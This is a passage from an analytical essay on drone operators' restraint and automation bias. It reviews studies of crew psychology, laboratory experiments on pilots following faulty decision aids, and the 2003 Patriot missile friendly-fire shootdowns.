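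On these figures, the drone pilots' rate was 57 per cent higher than the other pilots'. But 27 per cent of the drone pilots had a previous mental health record, compared with 16 per cent of the others, and they had also tended to serve longer and deploy more often. After Otto and Webber adjusted for these differences and for age, the drone pilots' rate was 1.1 times the other pilots'. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.9 to 1.5, so the true rate could have been from 10 per cent lower to 50 per cent higher.

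We can learn little from this comparison about Burridge's inexperienced operator, because only 82 of the 709 drone pilots had never deployed. Most had previously deployed as pilots of manned aircraft. All Air Force pilots had also passed psychological screening, and they had a reason to hide any problems, since a diagnosis typically kept them from flying for six months to a year. Screening and concealment would lower the recorded rates in both groups.

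Norrholm and colleagues conclude that drone crews generally report more psychiatric symptoms than crews of manned aircraft. But they also cite Air Force records up to June 2019 in which drone pilots and pilots of manned aircraft both had lower mental health risks than people in other Air Force jobs, while drone support staff had about the same risks as those other workers. These statistics don't establish that drone pilots are unusually damaged by their work, and they don't measure how readily crews fire weapons.

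### What crews see and feel

Interviews give a better idea of how operators experience an attack. Between July 2016 and February 2018, Lee spoke to 45 serving members of the RAF's Reaper crews, 21 former members and 24 spouses and partners. He also observed both Reaper squadrons at work.

Bomber crews in the Second World War flew as high as 25,000 feet and might see a burning city but not the people in it. Reaper crews were thousands of miles from their targets but saw them in detail. Lee calls this the distance paradox. He thought the camera's highest resolution gave crews a view not much different from that of a First World War pilot firing at another aircraft from about 100 yards. If he is right, the "morality of altitude" does not simply get worse with the operator's distance from the target.

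Drone crews could also watch a target for much longer than a passing pilot could. One former fast-jet pilot told Lee that they might follow a man for weeks and learn when he ate, when he drove to the mosque and how he played with his children. After the attack, they stayed to watch his family receive the body. Lee had argued in an earlier chapter in *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* that long observation before and after an attack could make crews more emotionally engaged with a target.

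The crews' physical reactions also contradicted the image of a detached game-player. Lee sat behind a sensor operator, the crew member who controls the camera and guides the missile, during an attack on an Islamic State fighter on a motorcycle. The operator held his breath for the half-minute the missile was in flight, then said his heart was "beating out of" his chest.

Not everyone reacted this way. Two of Lee's interviewees each reached a point where they could no longer kill a lawful target. Another experienced crew member said he was "absolutely cold" during an attack and that his heart rate barely moved. He resembled the callous operator that critics fear, but he told Lee that he followed the rules of engagement.

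Joseph Campo, a US Air Force officer who had flown both F-16s and drones, interviewed 111 Predator and Reaper crew members from 13 squadrons, all of whom had killed by remote control. About 74 per cent reported an emotional reaction to their first strike, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. When Campo also counted changes in their thinking and social behaviour, only 3.6 per cent had no reaction.

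His results support Lee's claim that crews can be psychologically close to a distant battlefield, but not the idea that long observation brings them close. Crew members who had tracked a target for a long time reacted much like those who had not, and high-definition video made no difference either. Crew members reacted most strongly after strikes in which friendly troops were in danger or the crew caused or nearly caused unintended damage. Perhaps seeing the missile land was enough to affect people who knew nothing about the target's family.

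Campo's comparison of newcomers with veterans bears on Burridge's worry about inexperience. Of crew members who had gone straight into drones, 29 per cent said they felt mentally disconnected from combat, compared with 16.4 per cent of the whole group, although the difference was not statistically significant. Yet these newcomers reported more negative reactions to their first kill than people who had served on manned aircraft. Former fighter and bomber pilots reported the fewest.

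The newcomers' greater distress does not necessarily mean that they were more restrained than the veterans, which would be the reverse of what Burridge feared. The veterans may have been better prepared. All but one of the former fighter and bomber pilots said they had felt psychologically ready for their first drone kill, compared with 65 per cent of those who had flown transport or reconnaissance aircraft. An operator who felt calm about a decision may still have taken great care over it, even if it horrified a colleague.

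### When crews refused to fire

Refusals to strike are better evidence of restraint than feelings are. Twenty-two of Campo's interviewees, more than a third of those he asked, described delaying or refusing a strike because something did not feel right. All 22 believed they had prevented unintended casualties or damage.

Jevglevskaja and Galliott recount a similar case from Lee's research. As friendly troops approached a compound from which Taliban fighters had been attacking for several days, an armed man came out. An RAF Reaper pilot had every approval needed to kill the man, but thought he was probably a farmer. The pilot refused to fire, even though the controller directing air strikes rebuked him over the radio for putting the troops in danger.

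Some crew members avoided killing even when they had no doubts about the target. About 4 per cent of Campo's interviewees had opted out of a strike to avoid killing, and half of those had tried to hide it from their leaders. Drone crews evidently do not fit the pattern in Dave Grossman's work on distance and killing, which influenced the idea of the moral buffer. Grossman had not found a single person who refused to kill at long range.

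Twenty-two people stopped a bad strike, and their refusals refute the claim that remote operators will attack whatever they are told to. But this count can't be used to estimate how often operators attack when they should hold fire, because it leaves out the bad strikes that went ahead. The crew members were also judging their own conduct, in interviews with an officer of their own service. Campo spoke only to people who had killed, so his sample excluded anyone who had always refused.

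Emotional closeness can also make an operator more eager to fire. Lee found that many crew members saw themselves as protectors of troops and civilians. One said the difficult times were when nearby civilians prevented an attack and the crew had to leave a dangerous person free to kill. Matt Martin, a former Predator pilot quoted by Jevglevskaja and Galliott, had watched atrocities by followers of the al-Qaeda ally Abu Musab al-Zarqawi. He wrote that nothing in his career would have satisfied him more than helping to take Zarqawi down.

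This complicates Burridge's case for emotional connection with the battlefield, because whether connection restrains an operator depends partly on whom he feels connected to. He may hesitate to attack a target he sees as a father, but may want to attack at once if he has just watched that man behead a prisoner.

The crews may also have behaved as they did partly because they were being watched. Staff in the squadron's operations room, at a command centre in Qatar and in intelligence agencies could watch an attack live, and the squadron might replay the video at its morning briefing. A former crew member told Lee, "You can't hide things". Such scrutiny might lead a potential bully to behave well. To separate its effect from that of conscience, researchers would need to compare crews who had similar views of their targets but different degrees of supervision.

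### Moral injury

Some crew members suffer lasting distress because they believe they acted against their own moral beliefs, even if nobody else blames them. Researchers call this moral injury, and many also apply the term to people who witnessed a wrong or failed to prevent one. Lee warns that the concept could become too broad to be useful.

Enemark argues that drone operators are at particular risk of moral injury because they kill without facing physical danger, move between war and domestic life, and see the people they target as individuals. He aimed to draw attention to this risk, not to measure it. One of his examples is Brandon Bryant, a former American sensor operator, who described his trouble as moral injury when an interviewer asked whether he had PTSD.

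Norrholm and colleagues describe a sensor operator they call Tom, who had watched a man for several weeks before guiding a missile into his house. A wounded person then ran from the ruins with a motionless toddler over his shoulders. Tom developed PTSD, with strong feelings of guilt, and began to avoid children's parties and other family events. His case counts against the idea that a screen prevents an operator from grasping what he has done. But guilt after an attack doesn't show how carefully the crew decided to launch it.

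Another of their cases, Jane, never took part in a strike. Her job was to investigate possible errors by repeatedly watching recordings of drone missions. After about three years she became irritable and withdrawn, and later had nightmares in which she was present at the events she had reviewed. She also developed PTSD and felt significant guilt, although she had made none of the decisions. Her distress could not have been a sign of restraint in using force, because her job did not involve using it.

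Lee thought moral injury was also likely when crews had to watch an atrocity they could not stop. For example, the rules of engagement or the danger to other people might prevent a crew from intervening in an execution. Their distress would come from having used less force than they thought right, and it might make them more willing to attack next time.

An operator's conscience may also adapt to killing. A sensor operator whom Lee calls Jake hated having killed people, and hated that he now seemed able to live with it. If this is common, the same person might answer a survey very differently in his first and fifth years. Researchers would have to follow operators through their careers, including those who leave, to learn whether they only become less distressed or also more willing to fire.

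Military chaplains have also become interested in these problems. *Remote Battlefields, Real Wounds* (Rinehart, 2026), published in the *Military Chaplaincy Review*, discusses the psychological toll of drone warfare.

### Comparing gamers with pilots

The most direct test of the "Play Station" worry is an experiment by Wheatcroft and colleagues (2017), who compared video-game players with private and professional pilots as potential drone operators. The professionals included airline and military pilots. According to Jevglevskaja and Galliott, the gamers were the best at recognising whether their own decisions were accurate as danger and risk increased, and were generally less likely to be overconfident.

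An operator who is 90 per cent sure of each of ten identifications should get about nine right. If he gets only six right, he is badly overconfident, and someone who relies on his certainty will approve attacks on the wrong people. The gamers' advantage is relevant to drone work for this reason, and it counts against the assumption that people raised on games must be reckless judges of risk.

But judging the odds correctly is different from caring about the consequences. Suppose two operators both correctly estimate a 60 per cent chance that a vehicle is a genuine target. One considers a wrongful attack as bad as a missed target, so he will fire whenever the chance is above 50 per cent. The other considers a wrongful attack four times as bad:

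4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8

Two operators may be equally accurate and equally confident that a vehicle is a target, but only the one with the lower threshold attacks it, because the other holds fire until he is 80 per cent sure. Burridge's bully would be an operator who sets this threshold too low, and comparing confidence with accuracy cannot identify him.

Campo's interviews also weaken the comparison with games, because his crew members played video games for an average of only 2.4 hours a week and none of them thought operating a drone was like playing one. Jevglevskaja and Galliott found some dissent elsewhere. One operator compared flying a Predator to playing the same level of a video game every day for four years, and an experienced pilot who trained 19-year-old recruits feared that they might be less sensitive to the gravity of the work. Her worry remains reasonable, because the views of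 experienced crews don't show how recruits who have yet to kill anyone see the work.

To test restraint directly, researchers could show recruits, gamers and experienced aircrew the same realistic situations under the same rules, including some where they should refuse permission to attack. They could then compare how often each group fired when it should not have. They would also need to count the legitimate targets each group let go, since otherwise an operator who never fired would appear to have the best judgement.

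### From one drone to many

Almost all this evidence comes from crews who watched their targets closely. Norrholm and colleagues describe a typical team as a pilot, a sensor operator and an intelligence coordinator for a single aircraft. The NATO task group behind Taylor's paper wanted one person to supervise several aircraft.

An operator supervising several drones would have far less time for each target. If he divides an eight-hour shift equally among eight drones, he can watch each one's video for only an hour. If software does most of the watching and alerts him when it detects something, he may see the target for only a few minutes before he has to decide. He might never learn that the target has children, or notice an odd detail that would make him suspect a mistake.

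Campo's finding about long observation suggests that even a brief view could affect an operator emotionally. But the crews he studied concentrated on one attack at a time and watched the missile arrive. A supervisor who approves a strike and immediately turns to another drone may not see the result, and would then lack the closeness to the target that Lee observed in Reaper crews.

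## Laboratory experiments on following the machine

An operator with several drones depends on software to direct his attention, so he needs to notice when it is wrong. In a laboratory, researchers can make the software fail on purpose and count how many people catch the error. They can also give the same task to people without the software to see whether they make the same mistake. Much of this research comes from civil aviation, where nobody is choosing whether to attack, so it bears mainly on how automation displaces human judgement and tells us little about how readily people use force.

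### Mistakes with and without an aid

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a comparison of people who did the same tasks with and without a computer aid. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) summarised the results. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, described the method in detail and gave matching figures.

Eighty students flew a simplified aircraft on a screen. Their main job was to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick. They also had to press the right button whenever a gauge moved into its red zone or the aircraft passed a point marked on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

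Each student faced 100 events over eight sessions of just over eight minutes each. The aid worked properly for 88 events. It failed to flag six that needed a response, and for another six it recommended an action that the gauges or map contradicted.

| What the aid did | Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right prompt | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
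| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Gave a wrong prompt | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The last figure in the row for wrong prompts is derived from Skitka's other averages by subtraction. When the aid stayed silent, she counted any response as a success, even if the student pressed the wrong button.

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce. Students without it missed 3 per cent, so the aid accounts for most of these misses. The students also followed 65 per cent of the wrong prompts, although the correct information was on the same screen and they knew which source to believe. (Skitka's discussion also gives 65 per cent as the aided students' accuracy on the unannounced events, but her averages imply 59.)

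Yet the students with the aid did better overall. They gave about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and about six fewer on the 12 events where the aid failed. If people kept behaving the same way, the aid would stop being useful once it failed on about one event in five.

That calculation weights all mistakes equally. If a mistake on a faulty event is more than about 1.8 times as harmful as an ordinary one, the students were better off without the aid. A drone operator who follows a wrong prompt may kill the wrong person, although one who misses a genuine threat may also let people die. A better average score is therefore not enough to justify such an aid in a weapon.

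The students followed most of the aid's wrong prompts even though they didn't think it was nearly perfect. On average they put its reliability at about 82 per cent, when it was really 94 per cent. Workload alone can't explain the misses, because the students without the aid had the same joystick task and noticed nearly all of the six events. Still, a busy person may reasonably follow a source that is right four times out of five if checking it means neglecting something else.

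Skitka suggested to Aviation Today that people like to take shortcuts. The article adds that people tend to make less effort in a group, feel less responsible for shared tasks and conform to authority, and that a computer may have the same effects as a human colleague. Her data give some support to the point about responsibility. Students who said that the aid let them offload responsibility missed more events (a correlation of 0.44) and followed more wrong prompts (0.66). But they answered this question after the experiment, so students who had relied on the aid may simply have been describing what they had done.

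### Pilots who knew the rule

Aviation Today describes a test of professional pilots, who have far more training than these students and more reason to take instrument warnings seriously. The pilots flew a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The researchers reminded them beforehand that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. During the flight, the alerting system gave a false engine fire warning.

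Almost all the pilots shut down an engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

These pilots' answers showed that they knew the rule and agreed with it, yet they did something else, so more teaching of the rule might not have helped. Their answers also weaken the defence that a fire in flight is an emergency and a pilot might decide to act on doubtful evidence before it gets worse.

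They may also have had a general habit, unrelated to computers, of shutting down engines when in doubt. Another experiment described by Aviation Today makes this less likely. In it, 75 per cent of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25 per cent of pilots who used paper checklists.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers also tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits. When the pilots described how they had made their decisions, they were likely to recall cues that they had expected but that had not been present. An operator who reports that he checked a second source may therefore be mistaken. Pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors, although the researchers' attempt to impose accountability had no significant effect.

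### How a suggestion shapes the search

A computer's suggestion can also mislead someone who examines the alternatives. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots four problems in which bad weather affected the planned route. The pilots had flown commercial aircraft for an average of 9,300 hours.

Ten participants sketched their own routes on a map, and the computer worked out details such as time and fuel. Ten others could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they set for turbulence and rain. The remaining ten had both tools, and the computer also offered them a route as soon as each problem began.

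In the first problem, all 30 pilots went north of the storm. Eighteen of the 20 who could get a route from the computer took the one it suggested, which passed fairly close to the storm. Only two of the ten who had to sketch their own route chose that path, and six kept further away.

Layton and colleagues attributed this difference to sketching. To choose the next leg, a pilot sketching a route had to zoom in on a point where the direct path ran close to the forecast storm, and he then wondered what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the other pilots looked at the computer's complete route on a national map and thought it looked fine.

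All these routes were reasonable, so nobody had made a serious mistake. But the researchers had not predicted the effect. They admitted that, as designers, they had overlooked the uncertainty in the forecast, much as the pilots who were given the automatic suggestion had.

In the third problem, the computer was set up to make a bad suggestion. It treated weather forecasts as facts and recommended an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms in Texas. Ten pilots were shown this suggestion automatically, and four of them chose it. Three of the ten who could ask the computer for a route also chose it, as did one of the ten who sketched their own routes without any suggestion from the computer.

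Too few pilots took part to establish the size of the effect. If the system's design made no difference, chance would still produce a gap as wide as four against one about 30 per cent of the time. How the pilots reached their decisions is more informative than how many chose badly.

Several pilots with the automatic suggestion worked out a better route to the west, but rejected it when they saw that moderate turbulence was forecast at some heights along its last third. They found no other option and returned to the computer's route without considering how uncertain the weather around it was. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

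These pilots compared the options but did not test them equally hard. When they found a fault in the alternative, they fell back on the computer's suggestion. A drone operator could make the same mistake if software marked one of two vehicles as the target. If he found a reason to doubt the other vehicle, he might approve the marked one without looking for reasons to doubt it, and a record of his work would still show that he had considered both.

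Olson argued in *Risks of Cockpit Automation* that a decision aid may take over a pilot's authority when its reasoning is too complex for him to assess. The Texas problem suggests that this can happen even when the flaw in the reasoning is simple. The computer had ignored the uncertainty of a weather forecast, something an airline pilot can easily understand.

It would be easy to conclude that people stop looking once they have a recommendation. Layton and colleagues' counts do not support this as a general rule. They recorded how many pilots in each group of ten worked out detailed routes in more than one direction:

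| Problem | Sketched their own | Could ask the computer | Received a suggestion automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 9 |

Over the four problems, pilots with the automatic suggestion explored more than one direction 22 times out of 40, and pilots who sketched their own routes did so 23 times. Pilots who could ask the computer explored more than one direction only 13 times. The automatic group explored less than the sketching group in the first two problems and more in the last two. Every pilot worked on the problems in the same order, so the change could reflect practice with the system or the difficulty of the later problems.

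Pilots who sketched routes without suggestions sometimes chose poorly too. In the second problem, four of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes went south into headwinds, which used about 3 per cent more fuel and took about eight minutes longer than going north. Three pilots in the group had never looked at the winds. In the third problem, one pilot went around the eastern side of the weather and used 24 per cent more fuel than the more sensible western route required. Requiring people to do the work themselves may make them notice some dangers, but it can also leave them with too many possibilities to search.

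### Approval without understanding

Management by consent protects an operator's judgement only if he understands what he is approving. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) tested this understanding in 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each pilot was to fly eight simulated descents while responding to air traffic control instructions, and each descent contained a different conflict.

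In some descents the instructions contained incompatible goals. In others the instructions were sound, but the aircraft's automation carried them out inappropriately. The pilots often failed to notice the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so did not stop the automation. They did particularly badly when the automation carried out an instruction inappropriately, and were most likely to miss this when it did more than they expected.

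In Olson's example, when a pilot enters a new landing runway, the flight computer deletes the height restrictions he had stored, on the assumption that he also wants a new descent profile. That makes sense if the aircraft will now land in the opposite direction. But if it is only moving to a parallel runway, air traffic control still expects the pilot to obey the old restrictions, and he may not realise that they have been deleted.

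A drone operator's consent could be just as incomplete. Suppose he approves a new route for one drone, and the software also moves a second drone away from the troops it was protecting. The machine made the second decision, but the log would show both decisions as his unless it recorded what he had seen on the screen.

Olson and Sarter attributed the pilots' difficulties to automation that gave poor feedback and was hard to predict. People who monitor a machine look for departures from what they expect, so if they have only a vague idea of what should happen next, they have little to compare the display with. Time pressure makes this worse, partly because people in a hurry tend to stick with one strategy.

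Greater suspicion of the machine would not necessarily have helped. Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that low trust in automated systems contributed to poor detection of conflicts, as did high trust in air traffic control. A pilot who trusts the controller has less reason to look for a mistake in the instruction. The finding about automation suggests that people can distrust a system without monitoring it carefully. They may not know how it works or where to look for its faults.

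Automation can also weaken a person's ability to intervene after something goes wrong. Olson describes a 1999 simulator study in which a system loaded air traffic control's instructions directly into the aircraft's computers. Pilots using it were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to a height above the aircraft. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, they did not know their height well enough to see why. Some reacted late or began looking for a fault in the autopilot.

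This is a particular problem for management by exception, because the operator's only protection is to notice an error and stop it in time. Olson and Sarter's experiment did not compare management by exception with management by consent, so it can't establish how much safer consent is. It does show that an operator who approves each action may still fail to exercise judgement. If he misses what is wrong with a proposed action, the action is likely to go ahead under either arrangement.

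### Several drones and frequent prompts

An operator controlling more than one vehicle must decide how often to consult the machine, as well as whether to agree with it. Cummings and Mitchell simulated one person controlling several independent drones, with increasing amounts of automated decision support. When the workload was low, operators' strategies changed relatively little as the support increased. An aid that doesn't displace an operator's judgement when the workload is low may still do so when several drones need attention at once.

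Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, examined how operators are affected when the automation produces new plans more often. They used three rates of replanning and a network of different kinds of unmanned vehicle. They started from the dilemma that automation needs a person's help because it is brittle, meaning it can fail in situations its designers did not anticipate, but giving that help may overload the person.

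If the software prompts the operator to consider a new plan every 30 seconds and each plan takes 20 seconds to assess, he will spend 40 minutes of every hour assessing plans. He may do better to ignore some prompts and watch the vehicles if the old plan is still good. But if a new threat has made the old plan dangerous, ignoring a prompt could be disastrous. A high rate of refusal may therefore mean only that he is keeping time free to watch the vehicles.

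### Responsibility after a crash

A person might also follow a machine into a harmful decision because he no longer feels responsible for the outcome. In the delivery-drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, the people left with a single response felt less responsible for the crash.

Boredom probably doesn't explain their answers. After each decision, the participants explained their reasons in their own words, and the researchers concluded that they had stayed engaged and had not chosen at random. Although these participants followed the machine nearly all the time, they rejected everything on offer at least twice as often as any other group, which made them slightly more willing to refuse than people who had several options.

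The participants who had a choice divided responsibility among themselves, the AI and its developer. Faas and colleagues worried about people treating the AI as a moral agent. An operator who does so may assume that its recommendations already account for moral considerations. Someone operating a weapon could assume that the computer had weighed the danger to bystanders, when it had only identified a type of vehicle.

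The experiment gives only indirect evidence about decisions to kill. The participants were trying to save a drone, and none of them had to accept or refuse an attack.

### Rejecting sound advice

Researchers have to measure how often people follow good advice as well as bad. If an experiment counted only how often people followed wrong recommendations, an operator who rejected every recommendation would score perfectly, even though he would be useless where the machine's help was needed.

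Skitka's students followed most of the aid's bad prompts, but they also failed to respond correctly about 6 per cent of the time when the aid was right. Some of these failures were probably slips made while they were busy with the joystick. Students without the aid failed on 18 per cent of the same events, so good advice did help.

Skitka's students also show that people can underrate an aid and still depend on it too heavily. They underestimated its reliability but followed it too readily when it was wrong. In Douer and Meyer's classification experiments, people who were poor at the task simply relied too little on a much better system, and were not good at recognising how much they needed its advice.

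A person may also have a good reason to reject advice that looks sound. In Layton and colleagues' fourth problem, the computer's northern route around a storm was about three minutes faster than the southern one and used about 2 per cent less fuel. A third of the pilots chose the southern one. The storm was moving north-east, and isolated thunderstorms in Texas can be unpredictable, so these pilots accepted the delay to be surer of avoiding it. If the researchers had counted every departure from the most efficient route as a failure to use the computer, they would have treated a reasonable preference for safety as an error.

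That disagreement was about values as much as facts. The computer's fuel calculations for each route did not settle how much fuel a little extra safety was worth. An operator who refuses an attack that the software recommends may likewise accept its estimate of the target but disagree about how much risk to bystanders is tolerable. Researchers can call a refusal underuse only if the advice was better by the operator's own legitimate standards.

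Automation may even improve a person's ability to notice failures. Olson cites studies of instrument landings which suggest that an autopilot can help if it reduces the pilot's workload without taking away the feedback he needs. A pilot relieved of the details of flying may also have a better idea of the overall route and its hazards. The danger in the experiments comes largely from machines that do part of the work and leave people poorly informed about the rest.

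### What a simulator leaves out

No lives were at stake in these experiments, and a student who missed a gauge lost only a point that he might not have known about, so real operators may check more carefully. But danger can make people obey a warning quickly, as the pilots' reaction to the false engine fire suggests. A warning of an imminent attack on friendly troops might have a similar effect. Higher stakes could therefore make operators miss fewer readings but obey more false warnings.

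Training is another difference. Layton and colleagues' pilots were expert flyers but had only about an hour and a half to learn the planning system. With more practice, they might have discovered that the computer did not account for uncertainty in the forecasts. The researchers found no apparent relationship between the pilots' performance and the amount or type of flying they had done, but with only ten pilots in each group, they could easily have missed a modest benefit from experience.

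The pilots also worked alone. In airline service, dispatchers and air traffic controllers help to change a route, and one of them might have questioned the path between the storms. In a second experiment by Skitka, however, 48 pairs of students missed as many events and followed as many wrong prompts as 48 students who worked alone. The second student in each pair also had arithmetic problems to solve, and the students lacked the shared experience of a real crew, so a practised team might do better.

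*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) notes that organisations as well as individuals may favour a system's output over contradictory information. If an operator's commander and intelligence staff all see the same computer-generated assessment, their agreement adds little independent evidence. Experiments on one person at a screen cannot measure how often this happens.

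The largest difference between the laboratory and the workplace may be how long people spend with the machine. Skitka's students met 12 faults in about 67 minutes, or one every five or six minutes. An operator whose system fails once in several months gets far less practice at catching errors and far more evidence that checking is unnecessary. But he also has time to learn the system's weaknesses, and may come to recognise the kind of image it often misreads.

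Long missions also increase the delay between a decision and its consequences. Olson points out that people find it harder to detect an error when a system responds long after they gave it an instruction, because their memory of what should happen has faded. On long flights, a relief crew may have to monitor the results of instructions that someone else entered. A drone operator who takes over mid-shift could similarly inherit a target list, and would need to learn why each target was on it before he could tell whether the computer had made a mistake.

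## Accident investigations and records of machine override

The best-documented accidents in which a machine may have dominated its operators come from air defence and civil aviation. In 2003, US Patriot missile units in Iraq and Kuwait shot down two allied aircraft after their computers wrongly reported incoming missiles, and it is unclear how much the crews decided. Override is clearer in the airliner cases, where flight computers pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

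### The loss of the Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot missile hit an RAF Tornado as it descended towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

The Patriot computer classified objects partly by how they flew. One of its categories was the anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar and so threatens a Patriot battery directly. The programmers had based the criteria on the many such missiles available worldwide, so the category was very broad. The descending Tornado fitted it, and the crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.

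They then checked whether the object was friendly. Military aircraft carry an identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder that answers a radio signal with a code. The battery could send an encrypted signal, called Mode 4, but the Tornado did not answer. The inquiry thought the Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without any warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler code, Mode 1, but nobody had loaded those codes into the battery's equipment.

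The crew had about one minute to decide and little else to consult. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They followed the rules for self-defence when they fired.

This was crowding out, because the computer's classification determined the crew's decision to launch the missile. Unlike many of Skitka's students, the crew did check, by sending an IFF signal, and they got no answer. But the computer had already counted the missing reply as a sign of a hostile missile, so the check only repeated the same evidence and could hardly have made them doubt the classification.

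Waiting would have been a better check, since the inquiry concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But Patriot crews had learned "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and their training had focused more on generic threats than on false alarms. Waiting also carried a risk, because a real anti-radiation missile could have killed the crew.

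US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the crew, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the rules of engagement and the battery's isolation. The two accounts are compatible but lead to different remedies. A better transponder would have saved this aircraft, but tighter classification criteria would also protect other aircraft whose transponders fail.

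The accident is also relevant to Burridge's fear of the distant operator. These soldiers fired because they thought they were about to be hit. A drone operator on another continent would not have had that reason to hurry, which supports Schulzke's argument that safety can allow restraint.

### An order that fired a missile

On 2 April, ten days after the loss of the Tornado, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. By then commanders had tried to add a human check, and John Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how it failed. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the 1970s and led the Army's later study of how to keep its crews vigilant.

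Patriot has two main modes. In semi-automatic mode (management by consent), it fires only if the operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode (management by exception), it fires unless the operator stops it. After the Tornado was lost, commanders left units in automatic mode but had them put their launchers on standby. The computer could then select a target but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready status.

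When the system reported a ballistic missile, the tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries below him were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. He either did not know about the mode or forgot it under pressure.

News reports of Central Command's findings differ on what the command centre ordered. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported that the centre had ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the official summary, in which the centre "ordered the targeted battery to launch status". That wording fits Hawley's version better. The difference affects who was in control, because a director who ordered a launch had accepted the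 computer's mistake, while one who ordered readiness had not yet decided to fire.

If Hawley is right, the machine did what the order meant in its current mode, but the person who gave the order thought it meant something else. That differs from both an ordinary override and ordinary crowding out. Olson's pilots faced the same problem when they entered a new runway and the computer also deleted their height restrictions. Barshi (2024) gives a deadlier example in *In, On, and Out of the Loop*. A fighter shot down Korean Air flight 007 in 1983 after it strayed off course, probably in part because its pilots did not notice that the autopilot had stayed in heading mode.

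The crews also seem to have reassured each other. Two batteries and the command centre all reported a hostile missile, which made them "increasingly confident", according to the official finding quoted in the Washington Post. Their agreement was strong evidence only if they could not all have been wrong for the same reason. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. If that interference affected both batteries, the second report added much less evidence than the operators thought.

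Hawley doubts that the crew knew they had hit an aircraft. He believes that there was no missile, and that the interceptor searched for one with its own seeker and found the F/A-18. Central Command's summary, as the Washington Post reported it, instead described operators mistaking the jet for a missile and did not explain why. If the summary is right, a more careful look at the jet's radar profile might have helped, but if Hawley is right, the crew needed to question whether the track was real.

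An operator could still have aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not doing so. Hawley considered this hindsight, since the director had acted as his training and commanders encouraged him to. A Central Command spokeswoman told the Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Trust, training and the number of friendly aircraft

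The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, called Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Patriot units engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas they were defending, and the board judged eight of the interceptions successful and the ninth probably successful. The units also engaged the two friendly aircraft, so two of their 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, were mistakes.

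The board thought Patriot's operating method suited a different kind of war. The procedure was largely automatic, as it would have to be against a heavy missile attack, and crews had been trained to trust the software. But over 30 days, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, more than 4,000 for each of the nine missiles.

A very accurate classifier can be dangerous in such conditions. Suppose that it detects every missile and mistakes only one friendly flight in 10,000 for one:

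41,000 ÷ 10,000 = 4.1 false alarms

4.1 ÷ (4.1 + 9) ≈ 0.31

Nearly a third of its alarms would be false. If it made one mistake in 1,000 flights, it would raise 41 false alarms, and 82 per cent of all its alarms would be false. In a war with 900 missiles and 41,000 flights, less than 5 per cent of the same machine's alarms would be false. Crews who had learned to trust Patriot in exercises full of missiles would therefore have trusted it too much over Iraq, even if it performed as well as before.

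The Army had also let some of the necessary skills decline. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing which found that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft "have atrophied". Hawley adds that the Army gave crews less training after the 1991 Gulf War and that training emphasised "rote drills", which the Army's own inquiry had also criticised. Drills teach operators how to respond to an expected symbol, but operators also need to recognise when the symbol is probably wrong.

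Long quiet periods made the crews' task harder. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Bainbridge had already argued that people cannot watch an uneventful display effectively for long. In that last minute, the crew must work out what is happening as well as decide what to do.

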